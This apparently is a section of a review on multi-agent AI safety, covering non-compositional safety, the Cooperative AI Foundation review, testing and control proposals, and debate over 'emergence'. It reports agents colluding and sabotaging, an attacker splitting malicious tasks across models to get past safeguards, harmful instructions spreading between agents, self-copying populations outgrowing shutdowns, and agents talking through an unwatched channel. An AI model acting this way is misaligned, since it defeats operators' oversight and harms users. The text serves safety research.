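Many safety researchers conclude from such evidence that testing agents one at a time cannot show that a group of them is safe, even if every agent passes. Harmful behaviour can arise from interaction between agents, and a test of one agent alone leaves that interaction out. One premise of this argument is a matter of logic, and the others are empirical.

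### From safe parts to an unsafe whole

A group can be unsafe even if each member is safe, and a single example is enough to prove it. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives about the smallest example possible, in which one agent has capability u₁, another has u₂, and reaching a forbidden outcome takes both. For instance, one agent might be able to read customers' bank details but not send anything outside the company, while the other can send messages but not read the details. Spera concedes that the observation isn't new, since security researchers have studied for decades how permissions combine to give access that none of them gives alone.

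*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs two series of agents, α₁, α₂ and so on, and β₁, β₂ and so on. Each agent is safe by itself, and αᵢ is unsafe with βⱼ only if i = j. A regulator therefore cannot use a list of approved agents to permit every safe combination and exclude every unsafe one. To permit the safe pairs α₁ with β₂ and α₂ with β₁, the list must contain all four agents, but then it also permits the unsafe pair α₁ with β₁. The regulator would have to approve combinations instead, or ban some agents that are safe with most others.

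Whether real agents combine in dangerous ways is an empirical question. Spera examined 900 records of AI systems using several tools and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more capabilities at once. This figure measures how often capabilities combine, not how often the result is dangerous, and most such steps are probably harmless. In his example of booking a trip, the system needs the traveller's profile, a flight search and a hotel search before it can find the best price. Spera works for a company and has a provisional patent on his method of checking for such combinations, so he has an interest in the problem being common.

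*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes more direct evidence of harm. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, an attacker divided malicious tasks between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model with few. When the task was to produce vulnerable code, single models succeeded less than 3% of the time and the combination 43% of the time. However, the attacker planned the division of work, so the harm did not arise from the agents' own exchanges.

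The other empirical premise is that tests on single agents would miss the harm. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) claims that collusion, cascading failures and information leaks between agents "cannot be predicted from single-agent safety evaluations". This is too strong as a general rule, because in the naming game researchers could predict what groups would do from single agents' responses to different histories. The claim is more plausible for ordinary safety tests, which seldom give an agent a long history of dealing with others. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in groups of Claude agents, says more cautiously that harmless quirks in individual agents "might compound into unwanted global outcomes".

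Even if all the argument's premises hold, single-agent tests still have some use, because an agent that steals when alone will probably steal in a group too.

### The Cooperative AI Foundation's review

The Cooperative AI Foundation published the review by Hammond and colleagues in February 2025, and later reviews have built on it. It has 44 authors from universities, AI companies and research organisations. Different people led each section, and no author necessarily endorses every claim. Some of the case studies came from a 2023 hackathon. The authors ran three small experiments of their own where they found no suitable example in history or published research. They looked for risks and almost entirely left out the benefits of multi-agent systems, so their examples show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

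Hammond and colleagues distinguish three failure modes. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to act together. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome, although another was possible that would have left at least one of them better off and none worse off. Collusion is cooperation where people want competition, such as between sellers.

One of their own experiments illustrates miscoordination. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules and another on Indian ones, then simulated an ambulance approaching from behind on a two-lane road. The American rules required moving right and the Indian ones required moving left. The two copies blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the extra training. Testing either copy alone would have missed the problem. But anyone who knew both rules could have predicted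 it without a simulation, so Bedau would not call it weakly emergent. The argument for testing groups therefore doesn't depend on emergence in his sense.

The review also lists seven risk factors, which are mechanisms that can lead to these failures. Four draw mainly on complexity theory, and the support for them differs.

| Risk factor | What it means | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Network effects | Small changes in agents or their connections greatly alter what the whole network does | Experiments with language models, and an analogy with power cuts |
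| Selection pressures | Training, competition or users' choices favour harmful behaviour | Experiments, and an analogy with biological evolution |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that respond to one another produce runaway feedback, cycles or chaos | Deployed trading and pricing programs, and theory about learning agents |
| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that no member has | Analogies with insects and simpler systems |

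To study network effects, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles and answer ten factual questions about each article after every rewrite. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Losing about 6% of the remaining correct answers at each step would produce a fall of that size, so errors accumulate here as they do in a ten-step pipeline. The network matters more in an experiment by Gu and colleagues, which showed that one manipulated image could spread harmful instructions through up to a million simulated agents in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of compromised agents doubles each round, for example, it passes a million after 20 rounds.

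In the experiment on selection pressures, Vallinder and Hughes had groups of agents play a game in which each agent does better by being selfish but all do better by cooperating. Later generations could inherit successful strategies. Groups of Claude agents cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 groups started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini groups were often below 60%. The models clearly differed, but the differences could come from how each model behaves regardless of which strategies it inherits. A comparison in which agents inherited strategies at random would show how much selection contributed.

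Destabilising dynamics is the only one of the four with clear cases from deployed systems. Besides the flash crash of 2010, Hammond and colleagues mention two pricing programs on Amazon that responded to each other in 2011 until both listed a biology textbook at about $24 million. These were simple programs, not language models. Mathematical work shows that learning agents can also behave chaotically, so that tiny differences at the start lead to very different results. Hammond and colleagues knew of no such case among leading AI systems.

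Emergent agency is the risk factor with the weakest support. It is the only one without a case study in the review, and the authors say they know of no example among advanced AI agents. They rely on comparisons, such as to a termite colony, which builds a mound that no termite could build alone. The July 2026 incident is a closer example, though it had no comparison group.

### Game theory and complexity theory

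Game theorists also study agents whose results depend on one another's choices. They usually look for an equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing its own choice alone. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Large and Complex Systems of Agents*, part of an online course, suggests, as a rule of thumb, that game theory may be better for a few agents whose interactions each have high stakes, and complexity theory for very many interactions that may each matter little. By this rule, game theory would suit two agents negotiating the sale of a company, and complexity theory a million agents buying groceries.

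The rule is useful but has exceptions. The Amazon case involved only two programs, yet the problem was feedback. Whether the agents' behaviour settles down may matter as much as how many agents there are. Hammond and colleagues point out that a single Q-learning program reliably finds the best strategy under modest conditions, whereas several learning at once can cycle without ever settling. Knowing the equilibrium is then of limited use.

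### Proposals for testing and controlling groups

Reviews from 2025 and 2026 broadly agree that developers should test groups of agents as well as individual ones. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for a mix of theory, simulation and field tests to identify failures that emerge between agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling all the agents in their deployment configuration and running them in a sandbox for many rounds, because some failures take time to develop.

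The size of the group matters too. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) is concerned with agents that could copy themselves and argues that collaboration can create a population threshold above which their numbers take off. Suppose each agent makes new copies at a daily rate of 0.1% times the number of agents N, while operators shut down 10% of all agents each day. The population then grows by

0.1% × N − 10%

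per day. A group of 50 shrinks by 5% a day, but a group of 200 grows by 10%, and the threshold is 100. A laboratory that tested only 50 agents would wrongly conclude that such populations die out. If it also tested 25 agents and found that they shrank by 7.5% a day, the trend would warn it that larger groups might grow. The paper proposes looking for warnings of this kind and calls the approach "ecological red teaming".

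Several reviews also recommend tests that mix different models. In a later paper on its simulated towns, Emergence AI argues that a model certified as safe in isolation may behave unsafely among other companies' models, though its evidence from the mixed town was limited. Testing every mixture is impractical, because twenty models give 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, even before varying the instructions or the number of copies. Hammond and colleagues note that developers may need to coordinate such tests but may be unwilling to share commercially sensitive information. They suggest that governments could help, and propose using smaller models as cheaper substitutes for advanced ones. That would be risky in tests of conventions, where different models often gave different results.

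Hammond and colleagues suggest monitoring macroscopic variables once agents are in use, such as the share of interactions that are between AI agents, whether the agents form clusters, and how central they become to the network. Unique identifiers for agents would make this easier. No single company can observe all of these interactions, so the monitoring would also depend on sharing data.

Other proposals limit how agents affect one another. Hammond and colleagues mention enforced pauses, similar to circuit breakers, and caps on the number of agents that interact. Crew Scaler (2026), a nonprofit, compared 16 existing security frameworks with a list of over 1,000 multi-agent risks and reports "significant gaps" in the frameworks. It advises companies to keep separate memories for different teams or workflows and to treat messages from other agents as untrusted. Emergence AI recommends software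 that checks each action before it takes effect and blocks forbidden ones regardless of the agent's reasoning.

Limiting connections between agents makes sense when harmful instructions spread from one agent to another. Let R be the average number of other agents that each compromised agent compromises. The spread grows if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. If each agent has ten contacts and 20% of attempts succeed, R is 2. Cutting the contacts to four lowers R to 0.8. But operators can limit only the connections they know about, and in the July 2026 incident the agents communicated through a service meant for installing software.

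### Whether "emergence" explains anything

A sceptic could accept all this advice and still object to the word "emergence", because calling a failure emergent may mean only that nobody has found its cause. If one agent deletes files while another is rebuilding their index, it is more useful to say that the two jobs ran at the same time. An engineer who calls the failure emergent and stops looking for the cause will not fix it. Few of the labelled failures in multi-agent software clearly required a second agent, so it makes sense to check for ordinary faults first.

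People can also use the word "emergence" to excuse poor design. Hammond and colleagues explain that legal liability often depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care, and that a developer or user may not be liable for a harm they could not reasonably have expected. A company whose agents cause damage therefore has a reason to call the result emergent and unforeseeable. That defence should weaken as more reviews warn companies to test their agents together.

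A further complaint is that the idea yields little practical advice. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which summarises the review, says that most of the dynamics it describes "have not yet emerged". If researchers can't say under what conditions these dynamics would emerge, their absence, however long, isn't evidence against the prediction. Hammond and colleagues call the understanding of the emergence of dangerous collective goals and abilities "rudimentary at best", and say nobody has convincingly shown that the existing formal measures are useful in practice.

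Better classification only partly answers this complaint. Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning* (2026) reports on researchers at a Fraunhofer institute in Germany who sort risks by type of emergence and diagram the feedback between agents. Such a diagram can help a designer notice a feedback loop, but someone still has to find out whether the loop amplifies or damps disturbances.

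Supporters of complexity theory can reply that measurable thresholds would supply the missing advice. The Amazon programs are a good test case. Suppose one program always charges *a* times its rival's price, and the rival charges *b* times the first program's price. Each full round multiplies prices by *ab*. If *ab* is below 1, prices fall, and if it is above 1, they rise without limit. With *a* = 0.99 and *b* = 1.25, a book that starts at $50 passes $24 million after 62 rounds. Testing either program against a rival with a fixed price would not reveal this problem, because the program would choose one price and stay there. But once someone identifies *ab* as the control parameter, the obvious remedy is for the seller to set a maximum price or stop the program from following its rival upwards.

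This explanation replaces "emergence" with a mechanism, as Anderson thought a science of complexity should. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) recommends the same approach for AI agents, starting from local rules of interaction and working up to coalitions and cascades. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) proposes that regulators intervene when risk reaches a set threshold.

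For language-model agents, thresholds are harder to find and may not stay fixed. The critical mass in the naming game and the majority force both varied from model to model, and the majority force sometimes changed with the wording of the prompt. A developer who changes the model, its instructions or the connections between agents would therefore have to measure the threshold again.
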